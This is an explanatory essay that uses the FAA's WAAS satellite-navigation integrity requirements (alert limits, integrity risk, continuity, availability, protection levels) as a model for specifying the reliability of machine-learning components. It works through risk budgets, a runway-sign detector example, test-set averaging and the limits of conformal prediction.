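# Specifying the reliability of AI components on the WAAS model: accuracy, integrity and availability as separate requirements

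## What WAAS requires, and why accuracy, integrity and availability are separate

The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) is a network of ground stations and satellites that corrects the Global Positioning System (GPS) for aircraft and warns them when a GPS position is unfit for use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it across the United States and parts of Canada and Mexico. The FAA opened the signal to the public in August 2000 and commissioned it for safety-of-life use in July 2003. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) lists 4,985 published WAAS approach procedures and 1,290 for the basic category of instrument landing system, an older technology that needs its own radio equipment at each runway. More than 179,000 aircraft carry WAAS receivers.

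The FAA set separate numerical requirements for how accurate a WAAS position must usually be, how rarely a dangerous error may go unannounced, how quickly a warning must arrive, how rarely the service may drop out during an approach, and how much of the time pilots must be able to use it. Developers of machine-learning systems commonly publish only an accuracy figure, so the WAAS requirements are a useful pattern for anyone specifying a machine-learning component of a larger system.

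### What GPS lacks for landing

A GPS receiver measures how long signals from at least four satellites took to arrive, converts the times into distances, and solves for its three coordinates and its clock error. The distances are always slightly wrong because the satellites' clocks drift, the orbits they broadcast are predictions, and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, delays the signals by an amount that varies with solar activity.

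These everyday errors are small enough for an approach with vertical guidance, which can tolerate a height error several times larger. According to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026), GPS alone gave heights in the continental United States that were within 6.5 to 8.9 m of the true height 95% of the time from October to December 2025, depending on the location.

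The US government did not design GPS as a safety-of-life system, and in rare cases a satellite broadcasts wrong data with nothing to mark it as wrong. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* lists five serious clock and orbit faults on GPS from 2008 onward. One was a sudden clock jump equivalent to 20 m, and in two others the clock drifted by about a meter per minute for roughly an hour. The last two were broadcasts of wrong orbit data, which caused errors of about 10 m and over 400 m. Throughout these faults, a pilot relying on GPS alone could have seen a position that looked normal. Receivers can catch such faults by comparing satellites, and the FAA accepts that method for cruising flight and for approaches without vertical guidance. For precision approaches, the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Specification* (1999) accepts only the warnings that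 WAAS itself broadcasts.

### How WAAS works

WAAS starts with measurements from 38 reference stations at surveyed positions across North America. Each station has three parallel sets of antenna, receiver, cesium clock and computer. Because the antenna's position is known, a discrepancy in the measured distance to a satellite reveals an error in the signal. The stations receive two frequencies. The ionosphere delays each by a different amount, so the stations can separate the ionospheric delay from other errors. An aircraft using the present service can't do this because it receives only one frequency.

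Once a second, the stations send their measurements to three master stations, where two processors handle them. The corrections processor estimates the errors in each satellite's clock and orbit. The safety processor independently screens the raw measurements again and calculates how wrong each correction might still be. It attaches an error bound to each satellite's correction and another to the ionospheric delay at each point of an imaginary grid 350 km above the service area. It then tests whether the bounds hold at the reference stations. If they do not, it widens them or marks a satellite as unusable.

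Uplink stations send the corrections and the bounds to geostationary satellites, which relay them to aircraft in 250-bit messages, one per second. For satellites that the network observes well, the corrections cut the ranging error from satellite clocks and orbits from about 1.8 m to about 0.33 m at the 95% level. Most people outside aviation know WAAS for this gain in accuracy, but the bounds matter more for landing. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* describes integrity as the designers' highest priority and the reason for building such systems.

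### The four requirements

**Accuracy** is how close outputs usually are to the truth. The FAA states it as a percentile. The 95% vertical accuracy at a place is the height error that a standard receiver there does not exceed 95% of the time. The figure would be the same whether errors during the other 5% of the time were 3 m or 300 m.

**Integrity** is how far a user can trust the system to warn of a dangerous error in time. The FAA specifies it as a permitted probability, a permitted delay and a condition that must trigger the alarm. The permitted probability, or integrity risk, is 1 in 10 million per approach, with an approach defined as 150 seconds. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, allows 2 in 10 million. In *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, Pullen, Walter and Enge convert the FAA's figure to one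 event in about 47.5 years of uninterrupted approaches.

**Continuity** is the probability that an operation, once begun, is not interrupted by loss of the service. It is a fourth requirement with its own number, though short accounts of WAAS tend to mention only accuracy, integrity and availability. Losing the service a few hundred feet above the ground is more dangerous than learning before departure that it is down, because a pilot who knows in advance can plan around the outage.

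**Availability** is the fraction of time during which pilots can use the service with its other three requirements met, so an operator cannot raise availability by letting integrity fall below its requirement.

For an approach with vertical guidance the values are these:

| Requirement | What it limits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Error not exceeded 95% of the time | 1.5 m horizontally, 2 m vertically |
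| Integrity | Dangerous errors without timely warning | 1 in 10 million per approach (FAA), 2 in 10 million (ICAO) |
| Integrity | Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity | Alert limit | 40 m horizontally; 50 m vertically, or 35 m for approaches down to 200 feet |
| Continuity | Interruptions after the approach has begun | About 1 in 18,000 approaches |
| Availability | Time with service | 99% throughout the continental United States |

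The FAA now measures WAAS against these accuracy and availability values. The continuity value comes from the 1999 specification, which set a looser accuracy requirement of 7.6 m in both directions.

The 6 seconds in WAAS is the time to alert, the longest permitted delay between an error becoming dangerous and the warning. Writers on WAAS sometimes mistakenly call it an "alert limit", which is a distance, the largest error that the operation can tolerate. Every specification has to set both, and confusing them hides one of those decisions. Six seconds is a round number. In 1999 the FAA allowed 5.2 seconds, relaxed to 6.2 for the first phase of the program, from the moment a bound fails until the last bit of the alarm reaches the aircraft's antenna. That limit includes the time needed to detect the failure.

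The Philippine rules, which follow ICAO's, also set these values for the satellite signals combined with a "fault-free" receiver, a hypothetical receiver with normal accuracy and no failures that affect integrity, continuity or availability (CAAP, 2023). Regulators have to cover the failures of real receivers elsewhere, so the 1 in 10 million figure is not the risk for the entire aircraft.

### The protection level and the triangle chart

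A receiver in flight cannot compute its true position error, so it computes a protection level, which is a distance meant to exceed the current error except with the very small probability that the integrity risk permits. A standard formula uses the broadcast bounds and the arrangement of the satellites to calculate one protection level for the horizontal error and one for the vertical. The receiver compares these levels with their alert limits as they change from moment to moment. If a protection level exceeds its limit, the approach is not available, even if the position is correct to within a meter.

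Engineers can measure the true error at ground reference stations because the positions of the stations' antennas have been surveyed. They can then plot the protection level against the true error, moment by moment, on a triangle chart, also called a Stanford diagram. The true error is on the horizontal axis and the protection level is on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. The bound holds at points above this line and fails at points below it. The alert limit adds a horizontal and a vertical line, which together with the diagonal divide the chart into regions.

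With a vertical alert limit of 50 m, a protection level of 22 m and a true error of 1 m, the system is in *normal operation*. If the protection level rises to 60 m and the error stays at 1 m, the system is *unavailable*, and the pilot loses the approach even though the position was accurate. If the protection level is 22 m and the error is 30 m, the information is *misleading*, because the error exceeds the protection level, but the aircraft is still within the distance that the approach can tolerate. With an error of 55 m and the same 22 m protection level, the information is *hazardously misleading*, because the aircraft is outside the safe distance and the receiver still shows the approach as usable. In the last case, the protection level is above the alert limit and the error is larger still, say 60 m and 70 m. No one should be flying the approach then, but the FAA requires integrity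 to hold during periods of unavailability too, so this would still count as an integrity failure.

Definitions of hazardously misleading information differ between documents. Under the FAA's definition, it is any error that exceeds the protection level for longer than the time to alert, regardless of the alert limit. The 30 m error above would therefore count. Pullen and colleagues report both usages, an error beyond the alert limit or an error beyond the protection level, and note that the second allows engineers to define integrity without reference to a particular application. That suits a broadcast service like WAAS, because the same signal serves landings with a horizontal limit of 40 m and cruder procedures with a limit of 556 m, and the ground stations have no way to determine which of them a given aircraft is flying. The FAA's definition is also stricter, since any error that exceeds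 the alert limit while the approach is available must also exceed the protection level. Two systems with the same count of hazardous events may have been assessed under different definitions, so a specification has to state its definition alongside its number.

### How far apart the quantities are in practice

In the FAA's report for the last quarter of 2025, number 95 in its series, the 95% vertical error in the continental United States ranged from 0.84 m at Salt Lake City to 1.69 m at Miami. (The body of the report has a slightly higher value, 1.704 m at Bangor, Maine, which is missing from its summary.) The 99% vertical protection level ranged from 20.4 m at Kansas City to 31.1 m at Los Angeles, where it was about 25 times the 95% error.

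The 99% is the share of the quarter for which the protection level at Los Angeles stayed at or below 31.1 m, not the probability that the bound holds. At each moment the bound is supposed to hold with a probability of about 1 minus 1 in 10 million, which is why it is so wide. A few hundred or a few thousand independent measurements are enough to establish a 95% error. Pullen and colleagues point out that neither data nor theory can predict errors at the level of 1 in 10 million as easily, so designers have to leave a margin for what they do not know. Pullen and colleagues think the WAAS margin is larger than many users outside aviation need.

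The FAA found no hazardously misleading events in the quarter, and states that there have been none since the signal became public in August 2000. While the vertically guided service was available, the error at the monitored stations never reached 38% of the protection level. The largest vertical error under those conditions was 11.1 m, at Iqaluit in northern Canada on December 3, during an ionospheric disturbance, when the protection level was about four times as large. This is strong evidence that the bounds held, but most of the receivers in the count are WAAS reference stations, and the system uses their measurements to set the bounds. An aircraft between stations, under a patch of disturbed ionosphere that none of them observes, is a harder case, and these data are weaker evidence about it.

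The report also shows that sites can be similar on one measure and differ widely on another. Mexico City was slightly more accurate than Barrow, Alaska, with a 95% vertical error of 1.88 m against 1.96 m. But protection levels were much higher at Mexico City, and the 200-foot approach service was available there only 87.5% of the time, compared with 98.9% at Barrow. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the less available service. Sites with the same availability can also differ in continuity. Houston and Miami both had the 200-foot service for 99.9% of the quarter, but Houston lost it 5 times and Miami 31 times. Many short outages interrupt more approaches than a few long ones, even when the total time lost is the same.

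An operator also cannot improve all of these figures at once. If the master stations doubled every bound they broadcast, the errors would stay almost the same. The chance of an error exceeding its bound would fall, but availability would also fall because the protection level would exceed the alert limit more often. A system with infinitely wide bounds would have perfect integrity but would never be available. WAAS is designed to give up availability when its bounds may no longer be reliable, as it did in January 2026. According to Lawrence, an ionospheric disturbance that began on January 19 interrupted precision approach service in the continental United States and Alaska. On January 21 a detector for extreme storms tripped, and vertical guidance was lost over the entire service area for an extended period. Guidance for approaches without a vertical component continued. The FAA is now introducing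 a dual-frequency service that should make such losses rarer.

### The word "integrity", and what an accuracy score leaves out

Readers from computing will know "integrity" and "availability" from information security, where integrity means that nobody has altered data without authorization. In WAAS, integrity fails if a message carries a bound that is too small, even if the message arrives exactly as its sender wrote it. The eight sources of error that *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* lists for systems like WAAS are equipment faults, imperfect estimates and effects of nature, none of them attacks. The FAA certified the integrity of WAAS for landing aircraft more than twenty years ago, and still lists authentication of WAAS data as future work. A specification for an AI component may well need both kinds of integrity, but it should give them different names.

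A machine-learning component of a system behaves according to a mathematical model fitted to examples, rather than rules that someone wrote. It might estimate the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, flag a tumor on a scan, or draft an answer for a clerk to send. Its developers usually test it on examples they held back from the fitting and publish the share it got right. Suppose two distance estimators are each correct to within a meter on 9,900 of 10,000 test images. The first attaches a very wide error bound to the 100 images it gets wrong, so the vehicle can slow down. The second gives those 100 distances the same narrow bound as the rest. Only the first is safe to act on, although their accuracy scores are identical. The score is an average over the test set, so a user can't learn from it whether a particular output is one of the bad ones. On a triangle chart with a suitable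 alert limit, the first estimator's 100 wrong estimates would lie in the unavailable region, and the second's would lie below the diagonal. A component that answers in words can't be plotted on the chart until someone has decided how to measure the size of its errors.

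## Setting the hazardous error, the alert limit and the permitted probability

Anyone specifying a system like WAAS must first decide how large an error the operation can tolerate and how often a larger error may occur without an alert. The tolerable error depends on what the aircraft is doing and what obstacles are near its path, while the permitted probability depends on how many aircraft land and what accident rate is acceptable, so neither number can be determined by studying the receiver.

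### The alert limit

*The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) lists ICAO's alert limits for each kind of flight. For cruising flight, the horizontal limit can be as large as 4 nautical miles (7.4 km), and there is no vertical limit. The horizontal limit is 1 nautical mile near an airport and 40 m for an approach with vertical guidance. Vertical limits range from 50 m to 10 m, depending on the type of approach.

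The designer of an approach draws sloping surfaces around the descent path and checks that no hill, mast or building rises through them. The FAA's *United States Standard for Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS)* (2002) covers approaches with a vertical alert limit of more than 12 m and up to 50 m. It bases the width of the protected area on older precision approaches, but the vertical surfaces on the performance of WAAS at the stated limit. The FAA could accept a limit as large as 50 m because designers keep enough space clear of obstacles, so the terrain alone did not determine the limit. People who specify AI components can often choose how much clearance to require too. A warehouse robot whose distance estimates may be off by 20 cm is safe if it stays half a meter away from people, but dangerous if it passes within 10 cm of them.

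Errors smaller than the alert limit can also cause trouble. For approaches down to 200 feet the vertical limit is 35 m, but the FAA learned from operational trials that this limit alone was not enough. A vertical error of more than 15 m can bring the aircraft to its decision height too close to the runway, and the crew may then try to land with an unusually high rate of descent. ICAO therefore added two requirements. When nothing is faulty, the probability of a vertical error over 10 m must be below 1 in 10 million. The probability that an undetected fault causes an error over 15 m must be below 1 in 100,000 per approach. A single alert limit cannot grade errors by size in this way, since an error just beyond it counts the same as one ten times larger, as Pullen and colleagues note.

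### Where 1 in 10 million comes from

Walter, Enge and DeCleene, members of the expert panel that the FAA set up to assess the safety of WAAS, justify the figure by the volume of traffic in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (2012). Commercial flights in the United States had made more than 10 million landings a year for the previous ten years. If all of those landings had depended on WAAS, a risk of 1 in 10 million would have permitted about one unannounced dangerous error a year. Only a small fraction are instrument landings in poor visibility, so the real number would be far lower, but the panel members thought that a larger permitted risk could noticeably affect the accident rate. They also expected traffic to grow, and reducing accidents while flights increase requires a lower risk per flight.

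Experience is a poor guide to risks this small. Walter and colleagues estimate that one person makes at most tens of thousands of approaches, nearly all under ordinary conditions. That person might notice a risk of 1 in 10,000, but not a risk of 1 in 10 million.

ICAO's panel on all-weather operations started from a target of fewer than 1.5 accidents that destroy the aircraft per 10 million flights. The panel drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it, and gave each branch a share of the risk. According to Roturier and colleagues, the satellite signal's share was 2 in 10 million per 150-second approach. Another ICAO panel then divided this share equally between failures of the ground system and errors that arise when everything is working normally.

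The signal's share is larger than the target for all accidents, which is possible only if some misleading signals do not destroy the aircraft, for example because the pilot sees the runway in time and corrects the path. Most AI specifications will rest on a similar assumption about the person or system that acts on the output. The author should state this assumption as a number, so that a reviewer who doubts that operators catch half of the dangerous errors can redo the calculation.

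Engineers divide the permitted risk further among the parts of the system. Braff's *LAAS Performance for Terminal Area Navigation* reproduces the risk budget for the Local Area Augmentation System (LAAS), a related FAA system that serves the area around a single ground facility. This budget also starts from 2 in 10 million per approach. It allots 1.4 in 10 million to undetected satellite failures, divided among six kinds of failure on each of 12 satellites, or about 2 in a billion for each kind on each satellite. Roturier and colleagues calculate how often a monitor may miss a failure by dividing the integrity requirement by the probability of that failure. If a component makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and only 1 use in 10 million may end in a dangerous error without a warning, the monitor may miss at most 1 dangerous error in 10,000.

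### The unit of exposure

A permitted probability has no meaning until the author states the unit of exposure, such as an approach, an hour or a decision. The FAA's figure for WAAS looks quite different from one unit to the next:

| Unit | Same requirement in that unit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One approach | 1 in 10 million | An approach lasts 150 seconds |
| One hour | 2.4 in 1 million | 24 approaches, one after another |
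| Time between events | 47.5 years | Uninterrupted approaches |
| One camera frame | 6.7 in 100 billion | 1,500 frames per approach that fail independently |

The hourly figure is 24 times the figure per approach, but it is no more lenient, because an aircraft normally makes one such approach per flight. Its risk per flight is still about 1 in 10 million.

The frame figure applies to a hypothetical camera that takes ten pictures a second, and it assumes that frames fail independently. That is doubtful, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a component that fails on one will probably fail on the next. WAAS errors also persist. Roturier and colleagues report that ICAO's experts treated errors as independent only if they were at least 360 seconds apart. An approach is shorter than that, so it counts as one sample, and the requirement per sample stays at 1 in 10 million. Pullen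 and colleagues guess that the interval is between 30 and 150 seconds. At 30 seconds, an approach would contain five samples, each with an allowance of 2 in 100 million.

Assuming that errors are independent from frame to frame makes long runs of bad frames look much rarer than they are, so the assumption is dangerous when it takes such a run to cause harm. When one bad frame is enough, the assumption is safe, because it can only make the requirement per frame stricter than necessary.

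Changing the unit can also require a change in the equipment's specification. Braff examined whether a LAAS ground station for precision approaches could also guide aircraft in the wider area around an airport, where the permitted risk is 1 in 10 million per hour. The approach specification allowed 1 in 100 million per 150 seconds for a group of miscellaneous failures, mainly of the ground station. Braff found that other failures would account for very little of the permitted hourly risk, so 99% of it could be allocated to this group. That share came to only 0.41 in 100 million per 150 seconds, so he recommended tightening the specification.

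Calendar time can make a fault seem rarer than it is. Walter and colleagues point out that a fault that occurs once a century still has a greater than 1 in 10 million chance of affecting a user in any given hour. (It is about 1.1 in a million.)

For software, the number of uses often matters more than how long each one lasts. At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million decisions, an online service that makes a billion decisions a day would fail 100 times a day. To fail only once a year, it would need a rate of about 2.7 in a trillion. Whether 100 failures a day is acceptable depends on the harm they do, so it may be acceptable for misfiled photographs but not for wrong drug doses. Dividing the acceptable number of harmful events per year by the expected number of uses per year therefore gives a better permitted probability than borrowing one from aviation.

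### Measured quantities

An alert limit applies directly to an AI component that outputs a measured quantity, such as a distance or a temperature. To set the limit, the specification writer finds out what the system does with the number and how wrong the number can be before it causes harm.

The alert limit may have to depend on the direction of the error. A car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle brakes too late, while one that underestimates it brakes early, which is usually only a nuisance. The limit may also have to vary with the situation, since an error of 5 m matters little when the obstacle is 200 m away and a great deal when it is 10 m away. ICAO dealt with a similar problem by giving each kind of flight its own limits.

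### Detectors: the runway sign study

The errors of a yes-or-no detector vary in duration but not in size. A camera system that misses a sign in one image and finds it in the next has usually done no harm, so the hazardous error is a miss that lasts until it is too late to act.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example in which a neural network looks for No Entry signs in video from a forward-facing camera on a taxiing aircraft. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. The crew are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment classes a malfunction of the warning as minor and permits it once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai leaves out the system's automatic braking, which would need its own assessment.

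The aircraft's speed and stopping distance determine how much time the system has to detect a sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 m in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The system may have to detect a sign from 85 m away, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network processes 12 images in that time.

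Pai takes the permitted probability from an earlier assessment of the system by Dmitriev and colleagues. In their fault tree, they allowed a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight for missed signs, with flights averaging four hours. They then assumed two No Entry signs per flight and halved the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai states this figure both per flight and per taxi operation, but it is really a probability per sign, because it was halved to account for the two signs.

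Pai then chooses a rule for confirming a sign: the network must detect it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of failure follows the binomial distribution:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to *i* = 12

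Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai limits *p* to 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000 signs. The network therefore needs to find the sign in only 90% of images.

Other thresholds would work too. With a threshold of 5 detections, the network could miss up to 17.7% of images, and with a threshold of 7, up to 8.7%. Dmitriev and colleagues had combined a threshold of 5 with a miss rate of up to 19%, using a different distribution. Under the binomial formula, that combination would fail for 4 signs in 10,000, twice the allowance. A lower threshold allows for a weaker network but makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms for future work.

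He also limits the share of misses per window to 18.7%, the expected share plus one standard deviation. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the others. A network that missed exactly 10% of images at random would exceed this limit in about one window in nine, though the confirmation rule tolerates up to six misses per window, or 50%.

Pai calculates that testing on 26,393 independent images, representative of actual use, is enough to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger discrepancy. He calls this sample size pessimistic because the inequality he uses makes no assumption about how the data are distributed.

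The derivation assumes that the camera works, that nothing corrupts the images in transit, that no other object looks like a No Entry sign, and that the miss rate stays constant over time. Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities to hardware and rely on disciplined development for software. Pai can assign one to the network because he defines it as the share of inputs the network gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs in service. The probability therefore changes if the aircraft starts using foggier airports, even if the network stays the same, so whoever sets the permitted probability also has to decide which conditions to average over.

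The weakest assumption is that the 12 images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. They show the same sign in the same light within little more than a second, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects a given sign either in all 12 images or in none. With a 10% miss rate per image, the system would then miss 10% of signs, 500 times the allowance.

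Pai replies that he uses the formula only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them with real image sequences, in which the images are correlated. This answer is sound for the requirement on whole signs, since a large enough test on sequences would reveal whether a network misses 10% of signs. But it does not justify using the 90% figure as a safety requirement, because a network can meet that figure and still fail the whole-sign requirement from which it was derived. The probability of missing a whole sign should be the binding requirement, and the rate per image should be a design target.

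### Text and actions

When a component writes text or takes actions, there may be no scale on which to set a limit. The error in a letter that quotes the wrong fee can be measured in money, but there is no similar measure for a letter that reveals one patient's diagnosis to another. Someone who knows the operation therefore has to list the harmful outcomes first. For an agent that issues refunds, the list might include paying the wrong customer and paying more than the order was worth.

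Each item on the list has to be clear enough for two reviewers to reach the same verdict. A pharmacist can check "recommends more than the maximum daily dose", but "bad medical advice" is too vague. Each item also needs its own permitted probability, because the outcomes differ in severity. That probability needs a unit of exposure suited to the item, such as a step or a task. An agent that takes 200 steps to finish a task could do damage at any of them, so a probability per step would make it look up to 200 times safer than a probability per task.

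Failures can be counted without a scale, and WAAS engineers also count them as yes or no. The lack of a scale matters more when the component has to bound its own error. A WAAS receiver can attach a protection level of 22 m to a position, but a letter has no comparable distance. At best, the system can estimate the probability that the letter contains one of the listed harms. The list can also be incomplete. A harm missing from it is not counted, whereas any fault that shifts a position, even an unforeseen one, appears as a distance from the truth.

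### Targets in existing rules

Guidance for large aircraft ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. The usual limits per flight hour are 1 in 1,000 for a minor failure, 1 in 100,000 for a major one, 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one and 1 in 1 billion for a catastrophic one. The rule itself requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause one, and the number is in the accompanying guidance. The FAA classes misleading information as hazardous during an approach down to 200 feet, but as only major during an approach without vertical guidance.

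IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels. Each level is a band of permitted failure probabilities. One set of bands applies to safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other to functions that act more often or continuously:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
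|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The standard does not govern WAAS, but the comparison shows how much the level depends on the unit. The WAAS requirement of 2.4 in a million per hour would fall in level 1, the least demanding. If each approach counted as one demand, the requirement of 1 in 10 million would be a hundred times stricter than the strictest limit of level 4. Pai's sign detector would be at level 3 per sign, but its hourly rate of 1 in 10,000 would not reach even level 1. Anyone who cites a safety integrity level for an AI component should say which column it comes from. The bands also cover only random hardware failures. For software,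 the standard prescribes development methods, so it gives no ready-made failure rate for a neural network.

The European Union's AI Act sets no such number. Article 15 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions for use must state the accuracy and how they measured it. They must also make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup and fail-safe plans. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 does not require providers to state or limit the probability of an undetected error. Article 9 comes closer by requiring them to test against "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, but they choose the thresholds themselves.

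Under the 2024 text, these duties apply from August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2, 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so providers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.

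## Deciding which conditions the probability must hold in

A landing system could meet a limit of 1 in 10 million per approach on average over a year and still be dangerous for the few aircraft that land during an ionospheric storm. The WAAS Integrity Performance Panel, the FAA's expert panel for WAAS, did not accept such an average. According to Walter and colleagues, the limit applies to each approach separately, including one at the worst time and place for which WAAS claims to offer service. Extra integrity in one place cannot make up for a shortfall in another, and approaches may not continue through a bad hour even if the rest of the day was better than required.

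### Many hypothetical users

A probability for a single approach is an odd notion, because only one aircraft can be at a given place at a given moment, and it has only one error. The panel therefore imagined a very large number of users at that place and moment, under essentially the same conditions. Some parts of the error, such as a mistake in a satellite's broadcast orbit, would be the same for all of them, while others, such as the thermal noise in each receiver, would differ. The probability of an integrity failure under those conditions is the share of these users whose error exceeds the protection level, and it may not exceed 1 in 10 million.

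The users have to be hypothetical because the satellites move and the ionosphere changes, so any real collection of approaches mixes high and low risks. Deciding which conditions count as the same is difficult. Walter and colleagues concede that defining them as conditions that carry the same risk is circular. In practice, engineers group conditions using what they know about each source of error. If an error depended only on temperature, they would group users by narrow temperature ranges and require the worst group to meet the limit. Most errors depend on several things at once, and if engineers overlook one of them, they mix safe and dangerous conditions in one group.

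Pullen and colleagues call this kind of requirement specific risk, as opposed to average risk, and would drop it for users outside aviation to get smaller error bounds and better availability. Dropping the requirement is reasonable for a shipping company that bears its own losses, since its gains on good days offset its losses on bad ones. Doing so is harder to defend when the same people always face the bad conditions.

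### When averaging is allowed

The panel allowed engineers to average over a dangerous condition if it is rare, random and unobservable. Rarity keeps any one user from meeting the condition repeatedly, and randomness means that nobody can predict when or where the requirement will fail. If the system can observe the condition, it should use the observation to protect the user, for example by widening its bounds. Engineers may be able to ignore a condition if the probability that it occurs is well below 1 in 10 million per approach.

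Ionospheric storms are certain to occur sooner or later, so WAAS has to meet the full requirement during a storm, and engineers can't average the risk over storms and quiet days. But the onset of a storm over the middle latitudes is rare and random, and WAAS takes a short time to detect it. For that interval, engineers may multiply the risk by the probability that a storm is just beginning. If 1 approach in 10,000 coincided with an undetected onset, the requirement would allow up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unannounced dangerous error during the onset, provided nothing else used up any of the permitted risk.

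An error can fail the test even if its origin is random. The antennas at the reference stations have biases of up to several tens of centimeters that depend on the direction of the satellite. The direction in which a particular antenna errs may be due to chance, but it does not change after installation. The biases may therefore add up in the same direction day after day at some places, and the panel advises treating them as though nearly all had their worst values at once.

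Learned components often resemble the antennas more than the thermal noise, because a trained network with fixed settings generally gives the same output for the same input. A speech recognizer that can't process one accent may fail on only 1% of calls, but it fails every time for a caller with that accent. Such a failure does not qualify for averaging, although a computer memory error that strikes at random during one call in a billion probably does.

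### Averages over a test set

A test-set error rate depends on the mix of cases the developers collected. Suppose they test an obstacle detector on 10,000 images:

| Condition | Images | Missed obstacles | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 19 | 0.2% |
| Night | 500 | 81 | 16.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The developers could truthfully publish a miss rate of 1%. A delivery robot that met half of its obstacles at night would miss 8.2% of them, and one that worked only at night would miss 16.2%. If the developers tested ten times as many daytime images, the published rate would fall to about 0.3% without making any robot safer. Night is predictable and a light sensor can detect it, so under the panel's rule the detector would have to meet its limit at night as a separate condition.

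*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this. The researchers trained models on a US health survey of 442,067 people to estimate whether a respondent had ever had a heart attack. The models could output "yes", "no" or "either", and the researchers set the cutoffs so that the answer would include the truth for 90% of people. It did overall, but the figure was 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and only 82% for people aged 60 and over, the group at highest risk. For 59% of the older group the answer was "either", which can't be wrong. The "yes" or "no" answers given to the rest of that group were wrong 44% of the time.

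Separate cutoffs for each group brought every group to 90%, but the share of older people who received "either", and whom a clinician would have to assess, rose to 71%, and 9.5% of the youngest group received no answer. The single answers for older people would still be wrong about 35% of the time, since 10% of all answers for that group are wrong and only 29% are single. A clinic that acts only on single answers should set its limit for those answers. The WAAS rule similarly covers the times and places at which the service is declared available.

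### What distribution-free methods can guarantee

Bin Tareaf and colleagues set their cutoffs by conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach a range or a set of answers to the output of any model. In the simplest version, developers rank the model's errors on examples that they did not use to fit it. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking. A range wide enough for 95% of the ranked errors, with a small correction for sample size, therefore covers the new case with at least 95% probability. The method is called distribution-free because it assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. But the ranking pools easy and hard cases, so the 95% is an average over all of them.

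Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, compare two guarantees. *X* is what is known about a case, *Y* is the true value, *C*(*X*) is the range, and α is the permitted probability of failure:

Average: P(*Y* in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

Case by case: P(*Y* in *C*(*X*), given *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α for almost every *x*

In their example, a doctor predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. With α at 5%, the ranges could satisfy the average guarantee and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if there are few enough of these patients and the ranges for older patients are right more than 95% of the time.

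Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, had already proved that no useful method can give the case-by-case guarantee for every possible distribution. When *X* varies continuously, any method that did so would produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every *x*. The data contain no other case at exactly *x*, so unless we assume that similar cases behave alike, the outcome could change abruptly there. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives similar limits from the theory of statistical tests.

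Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement, so that the guarantee must hold only in groups that make up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to require average coverage of 1 − αδ, which is 99.5% when α is 5% and δ is 10%. If only 0.5% of all ranges fail, the failure rate in any tenth of the population can't exceed 5%, even if all the failures occur there. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can achieve the weaker guarantee with ranges that are substantially narrower on average than the crude method's. To keep the failure rate at or below 1 in 10 million in every group that makes up at least 1% of uses, a developer would need an average failure rate of 1 in a billion.

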